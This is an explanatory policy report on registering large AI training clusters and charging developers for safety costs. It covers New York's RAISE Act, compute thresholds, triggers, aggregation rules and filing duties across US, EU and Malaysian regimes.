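# Registering large AI training clusters and charging them for shared safety costs

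## What compute registers and safety charges are for

A compute register is an official list of the organisations that own very large AI computing clusters or carry out very large AI training runs. A safety charge is money an authority collects from them, either to cover the cost of supervising them or to pay for safety work that benefits all of them and the public. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates both. Malaysia is drafting disclosure rules for data centres and their chips, and members of the US Congress have introduced several related bills.

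### A company plans a cluster

A hypothetical company plans a cluster with the capacity of 150,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that is the usual yardstick. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job, in one building or several. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the hardware would cost $4.5 billion. The assumed power draw is around 200 megawatts, including servers and cooling.

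A register of clusters would record who operates each site, where it is and how many chips it holds. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described nearly that list in November 2026, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A register of developers covers the company instead. In New York, a developer would have to give its trading names and addresses, three named contacts and, if privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It would not have to report any chips. It would have to file only if it had started a training run above the statutory size and its group had taken more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could therefore fill a site with chips without having to register.

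New York's law sets no amount for the charge, but requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act. Two invented examples show roughly how much money is in dispute. If the responsible office cost $10 million a year and five registrants split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. A shared safety budget could be larger. If an authority wanted $500 million a year and divided it by capacity among clusters that together held the equivalent of 5 million H100s, the company's 3% share would be $15 million, or about a third of one per cent of its hardware bill.

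If the company doesn't file, the penalty in New York is low. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office may, after a hearing, levy $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus an amount equal to the assessments owed. A year without a filing adds $365,000, roughly the cost of twelve of the 150,000 chips. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for each later one. It is unclear how the state would use these powers against a company that never registers. A spokesperson declined to give details, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

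### Operations, and operations per second

A training run is the computation in which a developer fits an AI model's parameters to data. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A cluster's size is the number of operations it can perform each second, measured in FLOP/s. The two relate as distance does to speed, and people who work on the subject still confuse them. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the FLOP thresholds in US bills as operations "per second", which would make the rules apply to hardware instead of training runs.

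The link between them is simple:

operations in a run = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the company's cluster peaks at 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% of peak, the cluster would need about 19 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a model counts as "frontier" in New York. A cluster a tenth as large would take a little over six months. A rule based on cluster size can therefore apply before any training starts, but it can miss large training runs on smaller clusters, which a rule based on the size of the run would cover.

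H100-equivalents express the computing power of other chips as a number of H100s. If a newer chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, 60,000 of them count as 150,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on the number format, because a chip's lead may be larger in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. If the register does not fix the format, each registrant can pick the one that gives it the most favorable count.

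Regulators became interested in computing power because it is unusually easy to count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties of compute that data and algorithms lack: large runs need physical sites that consume a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and compute can be counted in operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the supply chain is narrow. Many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Training runs have also become too large for most organisations. Belfield puts GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more, and expects regulators to deal with five to ten companies.

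He acknowledges that the case for counting chips would weaken if scaling stopped producing worthwhile gains, or if better algorithms or training spread over distant sites removed the need for one huge cluster. Ansari names the same threats and thinks that the opportunity created by concentrated chip manufacturing, on which hardware controls depend, is already shrinking.

### Registration, licence, fee, tax

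Debates about these regimes often run four instruments together, and an argument against one of them may not touch the others.

A company that registers only has to inform the authority and can then carry on, whereas a company that needs a licence must apply and wait for a decision, which may be a refusal. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a current example of licensing. Under a US Commerce Department rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, and overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to secure one.

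New York's law looks like a licence at first sight, since no large developer may operate a frontier model there without a current filing and payment. But Section 1428 gives the office no ground for refusing a complete filing, which makes it registration with a condition attached. The boundary can move, though. Belfield sketches a path on which notice of a planned run grows into a risk assessment and eventually into approval in advance, as regulators already require for rocket launches. Anyone who objects to licensing has some reason to look hard at a register, then, even a modest one. (The word "licence" also turns up in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, but there it is the outside verifiers who would need one, as the advocacy group Fathom (2026) describes it.)

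A fee pays for supervision and should rise and fall with its cost. New York's assessment is an example. A tax is not tied to that cost. A government may levy one to raise revenue or to discourage the taxed activity, but these aims conflict, because a tax that succeeds in discouraging large clusters will collect little from them. A levy for a shared safety budget is not quite a fee or a tax, because it raises more money than supervision requires but reserves that money for a purpose connected with the payers.

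Grid charges serve another purpose. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, would have state regulators consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The House vote suggests support for making data centres pay for costs they cause, but it gives little indication of whether members would support a safety levy, where the link between payer and cost is much harder to show.

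### What registration is supposed to achieve

The most basic purpose of a register is to let governments know who is at the frontier of AI. Until recently, Belfield writes, governments learned of a new system when its developer announced it, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them. They may know even less about hardware. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Malaysia's Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of importers so his officials could fill in their own registry.

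Registration also helps an authority attach safety duties to the right companies. Size is known before training, but developers often discover what a model can do only afterwards, sometimes after releasing it, so a rule that waited for proof of a dangerous capability would come late. New York's large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These duties apply whether or not a developer registers, but the office can use the register to check for missing reports.

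The remaining purpose is to prepare for a domestic emergency or a treaty. New York asks for three contacts, which is sensible if someone must be reachable at night. It does not ask where the chips are, which an official who needed to have a run stopped would want to know. For treaties, Belfield proposes an international agency to check domestic regimes, backed by an agreement that only states with a certified regime may import advanced chips. Chip registers would supply the declarations of computing power. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chips, are among the least mature, so for now an authority largely has to take these declarations on trust.

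These purposes require different registers. Safety duties apply to whoever trains the model, but a register for emergencies or treaties has to list the site and the chips, which may belong to someone else.

### What the charge is supposed to achieve

Advocates argue that charges provide funding and make costs fairer between payers. H.R. 9183, introduced in June 2026, illustrates the need for funding. It would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, but it authorises no additional money for the agency. New York's assessment does provide funding, but only for administration. The state's new centre for evaluating advanced AI systems, at Binghamton University, relies on $55 million in donations and capital.

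Fairness between payers depends on when they start paying as much as on how much they pay. Section 1428 divides the running costs of the Act among large developers and contains no catch-up payment, so a company that crosses the trigger after others have registered and paid owes nothing toward the cost of setting up the office. This hardly matters for supervision, but it might for shared safety research, because a testing method that five companies paid for is just as useful to a sixth that did not. A shared budget is meant to prevent this kind of free-riding.

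### The main objections

Size is a poor proxy for danger. Ansari notes that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated because the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and that developers can stay below it, for instance by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Belfield concedes that rules tied to capabilities would be more direct, and defends using size only because a regulator can know it in time. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want obligations to depend on what a system can do. Belfield's concession seems right, so a register can justify questioning a company that crosses a threshold, but it gives only a weak reason to conclude that the company's model is dangerous.

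A register also collects commercially valuable secrets, such as chip counts and customer lists, and a central file of sites would interest a foreign intelligence service. An analyst notes in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that most data centre operators in Malaysia have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that firms that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines. He proposes a confidential reporting channel, which addresses the worry about competitors better than the worry about spies.

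Critics say charges protect incumbents, because a flat $2 million is trivial for a giant company but painful for a young rival. OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing in 2023, noted by CSIS, gives some grounds for this suspicion. Belfield, writing about compliance costs in general, replies that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can afford the paperwork. New York instead exempts companies below a revenue threshold, which spares newcomers but also lets them benefit from work that others have funded.

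Another problem is that some companies will not file. Ansari observes that American, European and British arrangements have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The authority could probably have learned what an honest company files by asking. Belfield proposes making access to chips conditional on taking part, which gives companies a reason to file that a fine of $1,000 a day does not. This works only while the authority or an ally controls the supply of chips.

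### From October 2023 to late 2026

The first US rules covered both training runs and clusters. California and New York then covered only training runs and added a revenue test. The two states use the same thresholds (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Attention returned to hardware in late 2026 because of worries about chips reaching China, which Lau, Frame and colleagues trace in detail in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

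| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order requires reports on very large training runs and clusters | Ansari |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts its AI Act, with extra duties for models above a compute threshold | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047, which would have bound compute providers as well as developers | CSIS |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order | Ansari |
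| September 2025 | California enacts S.B. 53, a transparency law for frontier developers | CSIS |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Mondaq |
| 27 March 2026 | She signs the final version, which includes the filing and the charge | Mondaq |
| June 2026 | A federal order creates a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release | CSIS |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduce the FRONTIER Act | Fathom |
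| November 2026 | New York opens its registration portal | The Paypers |
| 12 November 2026 | Malaysia's trade minister announces plans for a disclosure law | *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department issues its rule on chips and computing power abroad | Lau and colleagues |
| Late 2026 | Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress, perhaps without Obernolte | Lau and colleagues |

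## Choosing what triggers registration, and at what size

A trigger is the fact that obliges someone to register. It should become known early, and someone other than the registrant should be able to check it. Legislators and researchers consider five main candidates: the computation in a training run, the capacity of a cluster, the power a site draws, the ownership of chips, and a company's revenue or spending.

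### Five triggers

The EU, California and New York all base their thresholds on the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, as did President Biden's 2023 order, which also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One H100 working at 40% of its peak completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ takes 2.9 million chip-days. A run of 10²³ takes 2,900 chip-days, or a hundred chips for a month.

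A trigger based on training runs applies to the developer, whether it owns or rents its chips, so it is a natural basis for safety duties. It misses the owner of a large cluster who trains nothing. It also misses some capable models, because a developer can build on parts of existing models or apply more computation when people use the finished model, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*.

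A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be when planning it, but learns the final total only when training stops. The US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2024) dealt with this by covering runs that a company planned to conduct within six months. The total will be hard for outsiders to check. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip types and chip-hours, but Ansari notes that these do not cover a developer's own machines or add up its use of several clouds. Meters inside the chips would fill the gap, but chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the new chips would take another four years to spread.

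The Commerce proposal also covered any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster trigger applies when the owner buys or builds the machines, whatever their use, but it misses long runs on smaller clusters. An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed, provided that the rule defines how to count operations. In the Federal Register text, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and owners must leave out the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros in the data. Without these conventions, two honest owners of identical machines could report figures that differ by a factor of four.

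Power is the easiest quantity to measure from outside. The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, the Senate companion to H.R. 9183, covers AI data centres with a rated capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. A utility learns of a large site when the developer asks for a connection, well before any training, and meters it afterwards. It may know much less about a site that generates its own electricity, which the bill would also cover. However, Ansari points out that power data alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Under the Senate bill, an operator would have to file only if the site also houses equipment for training or running AI.

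An ownership trigger applies to anyone who holds more than a set number of advanced chips, whether or not they are networked. It can take effect at the sale or at customs, and the authority can check filings against the manufacturer's sales records. But the owner and the user are often different companies, so a developer that rents all its chips would not appear in a register of owners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this split in its guidance on a January 2025 export rule, which the government has since rescinded. Because one party may own the building, another the chips, and a third may use them, BIS told the owner of the chips to apply.

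New York combines a threshold for run size with one for group revenue, which must be above $500 million. Auditors check revenue and tax offices record it, so an authority can verify it more easily than any technical figure, though only after the year ends. A revenue test alone would also cover large companies that don't train AI, such as supermarkets, and would miss well-funded start-ups. A spending test would cover those start-ups. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, which is hard to hide in a company's accounts. A company that owns its chips could hide the spending more easily, because it can spread their cost over several years and projects.

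A law covers more companies if it joins its triggers with "or" than if it joins them with "and". New York requires both a large run and large revenue, so each test removes companies from the register. The 2024 proposal required a report for either a large run or a large cluster, so each test caught some cases the other missed. "Or" seems better for a register, because an unnecessary filing means some extra paperwork for a company, while a missing one leaves the authority unaware of a site. A revenue condition makes more sense for a charge, because it protects companies that cannot pay.

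### Four thresholds on one scale

Regulators have set cluster thresholds in several units. The US export rule of November 2026 uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rule requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to Chinese and certain other foreign companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same H100 figure, citing TechCrunch.

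A draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) has the lowest threshold. It would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls it the most restrictive proposal in the literature.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Meta Eagle Mountain* that one Meta data centre holds the equivalent of 151,000 H100s and that its computing equipment draws 133 megawatts. That is about 1,135 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

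| Threshold | Conversion | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations per second (US proposal, 2024) | 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 50 megawatts (House and Senate bills, 2026) | 50 × 151,000 ÷ 133 | about 57,000 | 51 days |
| 12 million TPP (US export rule, November 2026) | 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 | 750 | 10.6 years |
| 16 H100s (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | none needed | 16 | 495 years |

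The times come from dividing 10²⁶ by the number of H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, which gives seconds.

The highest threshold is more than 6,000 times the lowest because the drafters had different aims. The export rule is meant to limit useful access of any kind, so it covers a cluster of 750 H100s even though training a frontier model on one would take an impractical ten years. Such a cluster could still reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over a year. Scher and colleagues want to make large training runs outside their agreement difficult. Their threshold of 16 H100s would cover some university departments, since that many chips cost $480,000 at an assumed $30,000 each.

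The 50-megawatt conversion is the least certain. Epoch's 133-megawatt figure covers only computing equipment, while the bills appear to count the whole facility's power use. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of the power, 40 megawatts would remain for computing, enough for about 45,000 H100-equivalents.

The TPP figure depends less on the choice of number format, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so its TPP is about 16,000 in either format. Setting the register's threshold in TPP would leave companies less room to pick a favourable format.

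The threshold for registering clusters also has to fit the threshold for reporting training runs. If an authority wants to register every site that could complete 10²⁶ operations within a year, it has to set the cluster threshold at about 7,900 H100-equivalents, or 7 megawatts of computing equipment. The cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal was more than twelve times as high. A company with 50,000 H100s could have finished such a run in two months without having to report its cluster, and the department would have relied on the company to report the run.

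A lower threshold would cover more organizations. According to the Federal Register, between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. A threshold of 7,900 H100-equivalents, or $237 million of chips, would probably add smaller cloud companies and some national laboratories.

### Why fixed thresholds drift

As chips improve, a fixed threshold in megawatts becomes looser because each megawatt supports more computing power. If computing power per megawatt doubled, an operator could install about 114,000 H100-equivalents just below the 50-megawatt threshold without registering. A fixed threshold in operations per second becomes stricter, because the hardware needed to reach it gets cheaper and more firms buy it. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second with H100s at $30,000 each costs $3 billion. If a new chip did the work of two and a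 half H100s for the same price, the cost would fall to $1.2 billion.

Two trends change which training runs a fixed threshold covers. First, developers keep starting larger runs. Ansari reports that the largest runs double in size about every six months, which is tenfold growth in 20 months, so a threshold that only the leading developers cross today will soon cover their followers too. Second, developers learn to train more efficiently, so a model of a given ability needs fewer operations each year and may fall below a threshold that an equally capable predecessor crossed.

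Developers have also moved computation to stages that the early rules barely considered. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt tasks many times, scores the attempts and uses the scores to adjust the model. The 2024 proposal counted any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning, but it did not settle whether the computation that generates the attempts is part of the training run. As this stage grows, the answer will more often determine whether a developer has to register.

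Thresholds for training runs don't cover inference, the computation that a finished model uses to answer requests. Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares three regimes (the EU Act, the 2023 US order and the British code of practice), none of which attaches any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that works longer on each answer. The hundredfold gap is only an illustration, but few researchers dispute that working longer on each answer can reduce the training needed. Cluster and power triggers handle this shift better because a machine counts the same whether it trains models or runs them. The Senate bill explicitly lists inference.

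### Indexing, review and company size

A legislature could have the threshold change by a formula. If a threshold of 10²⁶ doubled every six months, it would be 4 × 10²⁶ after one year and 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two. Companies could plan for the increases, and the register would stay about the same size.

It is hard to decide which trend the formula should follow, because larger training runs are a reason to raise the threshold and more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Raising it works for a register meant to list the leading companies, but works badly for one meant to track dangerous models, because a model that worried officials in 2026 will be no safer in 2028, when similar models fall below the threshold. A formula also writes a past trend into law. If runs stopped growing while the threshold kept doubling, it would eventually exceed the size of every run in the world.

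Periodic review leaves the decision to officials. Article 51(3) of the EU Act provides for changes to the 10²⁵ line but gives no formula for them. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari reports, would raise the line to 10²⁶ and review it at intervals. The US proposal of 2024 was also meant to be updated, but the president revoked the underlying order four months later. By then the department had proposed little more than a change to the network speed in the definition of a cluster. Reviews are also slow. If the largest runs kept doubling in size every six months, they would grow tenfold while an authority spent 20 months consulting and deciding. Each review also gives companies just above the line another chance to lobby.

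Triggers based on a company's revenue or spending avoid the need to count computing operations. A revenue threshold shifts only with inflation and the growth of the business, and applying it doesn't require an engineer. However, it could miss a state-funded laboratory that trains very large models but has little revenue. A spending threshold tracks training more closely, but it too shifts over time, because each dollar buys more computation as chips improve.

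If companies only have to register, periodic review of the threshold is probably good enough. When officials update it late, growing training runs and cheaper hardware will bring in companies that need not have filed, but filing costs them little. More efficient training is a better reason to update quickly, because it lets capable models fall below the threshold and go unregistered. Bringing in companies unnecessarily becomes a more serious problem once registration carries a charge or safety duties, because each of them then faces a substantial expense.

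### Adding up sites, affiliates and purchases

An aggregation rule determines what an authority adds together before checking the total against a threshold. Suppose a company runs three sites of 40 megawatts each, several hundred kilometres apart, and each holds about 45,000 H100-equivalents. Each site is below the thresholds of 50 megawatts and 10²⁰ operations per second. Together they have 120 megawatts and 136,000 H100-equivalents, which is well above both thresholds.

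The 2024 proposal would treat machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected" by data centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that if site A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three count as one cluster even if A and C have no direct link. The 2023 order had used 100 gigabits per second, so the proposal narrowed the definition. An engineer can check a link speed, but the definition then depends on a single number that will become outdated. It is also unclear whether "data center networking" includes long-distance cables between sites.

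The Senate bill counts "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" together. It does not define "otherwise connected", which might mean a fibre cable, a shared substation or just common management.

The November 2026 export rule treats data centres as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This test would probably cover the three sites if the company ran them as one system, whatever the distance between them. But it is harder to check, because it depends on software that the operator can change quickly. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether theirs count together, and suggests that companies consider submitting comments on the point. A register could use the same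 test and presume that connected sites under common control work together unless the owner shows otherwise, since the owner has the evidence.

Affiliates raise a similar problem. The 2024 proposal applied to each US person or company separately and had no rule for adding up the holdings of subsidiaries. Developers often put each large building in its own company for ordinary financial reasons, which could leave several owners with nothing to report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the export rule uses a customer's ultimate parent to establish where the customer belongs. A register could use the same link to add up the chips of every company under one parent. Joint ventures need a separate rule, because when two owners have equal shares, neither may count as the parent. A register could list the whole cluster under both owners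 without harm, but an authority that bases a charge on capacity would have to avoid billing for it twice.

Nine orders of 12,000 H100s bring a company's holdings to 108,000, though no single order comes near 100,000. The authority should therefore test the total after each purchase and deduct chips that the owner sells or scraps. The rescinded 2025 export rule used similar running totals for countries. BIS explained that the TPP in each approved licence application counted against the host country's allocation.

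A company can also cross a threshold without buying a chip, by taking over a rival or linking two data halls. The 2024 proposal dealt with takeovers by covering anyone "coming into possession" of a cluster. Under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A register needs a similar rule for when clusters change owners or are linked together.

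### Memory thresholds and chip registries

Aggregation works only for sites the authority knows about. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds in simulations that training runs spread over sites below a registration threshold can still exceed regulatory limits, though at extra cost.

Rahman recommends that owners register clusters by memory as well as by speed. A cluster's memory limits how large a model it can hold, so a memory threshold would bring in sites that a speed threshold leaves out. A January 2026 US export rule is a partial precedent (Federal Register, 2026). It pairs a limit of 21,000 TPP per chip with a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth. Bandwidth measures how fast a chip can read its memory rather than how much memory it has, but the rule shows that regulators can write two technical limits into one test. If a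 register counted only the memory attached to AI chips, ordinary business servers would stay out of it.

The other remedy is to track the chips. In its comment on the 2024 proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, asked BIS to create a registry of any large aggregation of advanced chips in the United States. A registry of individual chips would go further by recording each sale and resale, so an authority could add up what one buyer holds across many small sites, even if no site reached a threshold. It would also take much more work to maintain, and it would start incomplete, because the authority would have to trace the chips that manufacturers sold before the registry opened.

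### Does computation measure risk?

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected that the 2024 proposal's computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects (Omaar, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The full comment (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) adds that open-source contributors often work informally or across borders and are not equipped to track ownership and security measures. It cites Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, who argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is not stable and that risk does not rise steadily with computation.

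The complaint about open source looks weak at the proposed thresholds, because volunteers do not usually have $140 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and BIS expected to hear only from large companies. But it has some basis in the text, because the Federal Register defines a company to include academic institutions and any other organised group of people. A loose consortium that reached the threshold would have to file, perhaps with nobody clearly in charge. This will become more likely as computation gets cheaper.

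Defenders of compute thresholds largely agree with the Center about the models that thresholds miss. Encode, an advocacy group that commented on the same proposal, called compute thresholds probably the best proxy available, but wanted BIS to modify or abandon them as soon as possible. It warned that a model trained narrowly on biological data could be as dangerous as a much larger general one. The academic defenders Ansari reviews make similar concessions. Pistillo and colleagues want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside the thresholds, and Erben and colleagues leave inference as an open problem. Ansari, too, would use thresholds only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

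Hooker's criticism therefore matters most when a threshold decides who must take expensive precautions, and least for a hardware register kept for use in emergencies, which has to record a cluster's location and capacity regardless of what the models on it can do. If a legislature later tied safety duties to the same registration, the authority would have to test the models as well.

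## What must be filed, by whom and when

A company that crosses a trigger must file a form. Legislators have made very different choices about who signs it, when it is due, what it covers, how often registrants update it and how much of it the public can read. This is partly because some wanted a list of companies, some of models and some of machines.

### Who knows what

Suppose a leasing company owns the 150,000 H100s in the example cluster, a data centre operator runs the building, and an AI developer rents all the machines. The leasing company can prove how many chips it bought. The operator knows the address, the power draw and who has keys. Only the developer knows what it plans to train and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run the model. If the law requires only one of the three to file, only some of the answers will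 be reliable.

An authority could instead ask each company for what it knows and link the filings through a site number. Officials could then check one filing against another. At the ratio Epoch AI found for Meta's site, 150,000 H100s draw about 132 megawatts, so officials would contact an operator that reported 60 megawatts for a building with that many chips.

None of the existing or proposed regimes does this. New York and the EU require the developer to file, and H.R. 9183, the House bill on environmental reports, requires the operator to file. The 2024 Commerce Department proposal came closest, because it covered developers and anyone who acquired, built or came into possession of a large cluster. But it did not define possession, so each of the three companies in the example might have assumed another would file.

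### Notice before training

President Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect two sets of reports. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models, or intending to, had to describe their training plans, say who owned and held the weights, and explain how they protected both. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

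The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. BIS, a bureau within the department, first used this power in January 2024 for a one-off compulsory survey of known developers. That September it proposed a permanent reporting requirement with two stages, set out in the Federal Register.

Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had started a large training run or acquired a large cluster, or planned to within six months. Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any follow-up. Splitting the process would keep the first notice short and let BIS adapt its questions to each company. A company with nothing new to report would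 have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The six-month look-ahead can give much less than six months' warning because companies file only once a quarter. If the example developer decided on 1 March to start training on 1 June, it would tell BIS by 15 April, more than six weeks ahead. If it made the same decision on 16 April, its first notice would not be due until 15 July. On 150,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have ended around 20 June, and BIS might not get answers to its questions until mid-August. An authority that wants advance notice should require it before each run starts. Companies would still argue about when a small experiment becomes the start of a large run, but they would have to do so before training.

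The proposal also did not require BIS to ask for a cluster's location and capacity, though the order expressly required that information. It listed four topics that BIS's questions had to cover, and all four concerned models. BIS could add topics and presumably would have asked for the location and capacity anyway.

The paperwork would have been negligible for a company that spends $140 million on a training run. BIS expected at most 15 companies to file and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours per company, or two months' work for one person.

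President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. But BIS had conducted its survey without a new regulation, so a later administration could probably do the same, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

### The EU's notice for each model

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or when it becomes known that it will. The notice is due without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may also argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject this argument. If the Commission discovers a model it was not told about, it can designate it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission must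 also publish a list of such models, while protecting trade secrets.

The example cluster could complete 10²⁵ operations in about two days. If the two weeks ran only from the moment a model crossed the threshold, the notice could arrive well after training had finished. The duty is useful because the two weeks can also start earlier, when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. According to the Act's recitals, developers can know this because they have to plan large runs and reserve the computing power beforehand. But an authority would find it difficult to prove when a particular company knew, because the company holds the most obvious evidence, its board papers and cloud contracts.

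A developer has to file a notice for each model above the threshold, so one with three such models files three times. This keeps the Commission's list close to what is on the market, but it gives the Commission little information about hardware, because a company that owns 150,000 H100s and rents them all out does not have to file.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York registers the company. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Besides the names, addresses and three contacts already described, the statement must cover ownership, and the ownership requirements differ greatly between private and public companies.

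A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or who did at any time in the previous five years. The five-year history helps trace an investor who sold their stake shortly before registration. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50% or more, so the form would not reveal a foreign government's fund that owned a fifth of the company, though securities filings usually would.

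The statement does not work as advance notice of training. A company becomes a frontier developer under the Act only when it starts a run above 10²⁶ operations, so its first statement cannot be due before that day and may be due much later. According to a National Law Review compliance guide, the Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer that trains in Texas may have nothing to file until it offers the model to New Yorkers. The revenue test can add another delay because it is based on the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

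Registrants must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A developer that grew from 20,000 chips to 150,000 would not have to update its statement, because the statute's list of required information does not include chips.

The office could also ask developers about sites and chip counts, which may be the quickest way to get a partial cluster register in the United States. The statute says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the law firm DWT notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the Act, which California's agency lacks under its own law. The statute's wording favours the office, though developers might object that the Act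 concerns the safety of models and not real estate. The register would still leave out clusters whose owners do not train large models.

### What New York has issued since autumn 2026

The department runs the scheme through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026 Governor Hochul appointed Marc Gilman to lead the work on the Act. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, from the local radio station WRFA, describes him as the office's first full-time hire. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers then had just over seven weeks to register before the 1 January 2027 deadline.

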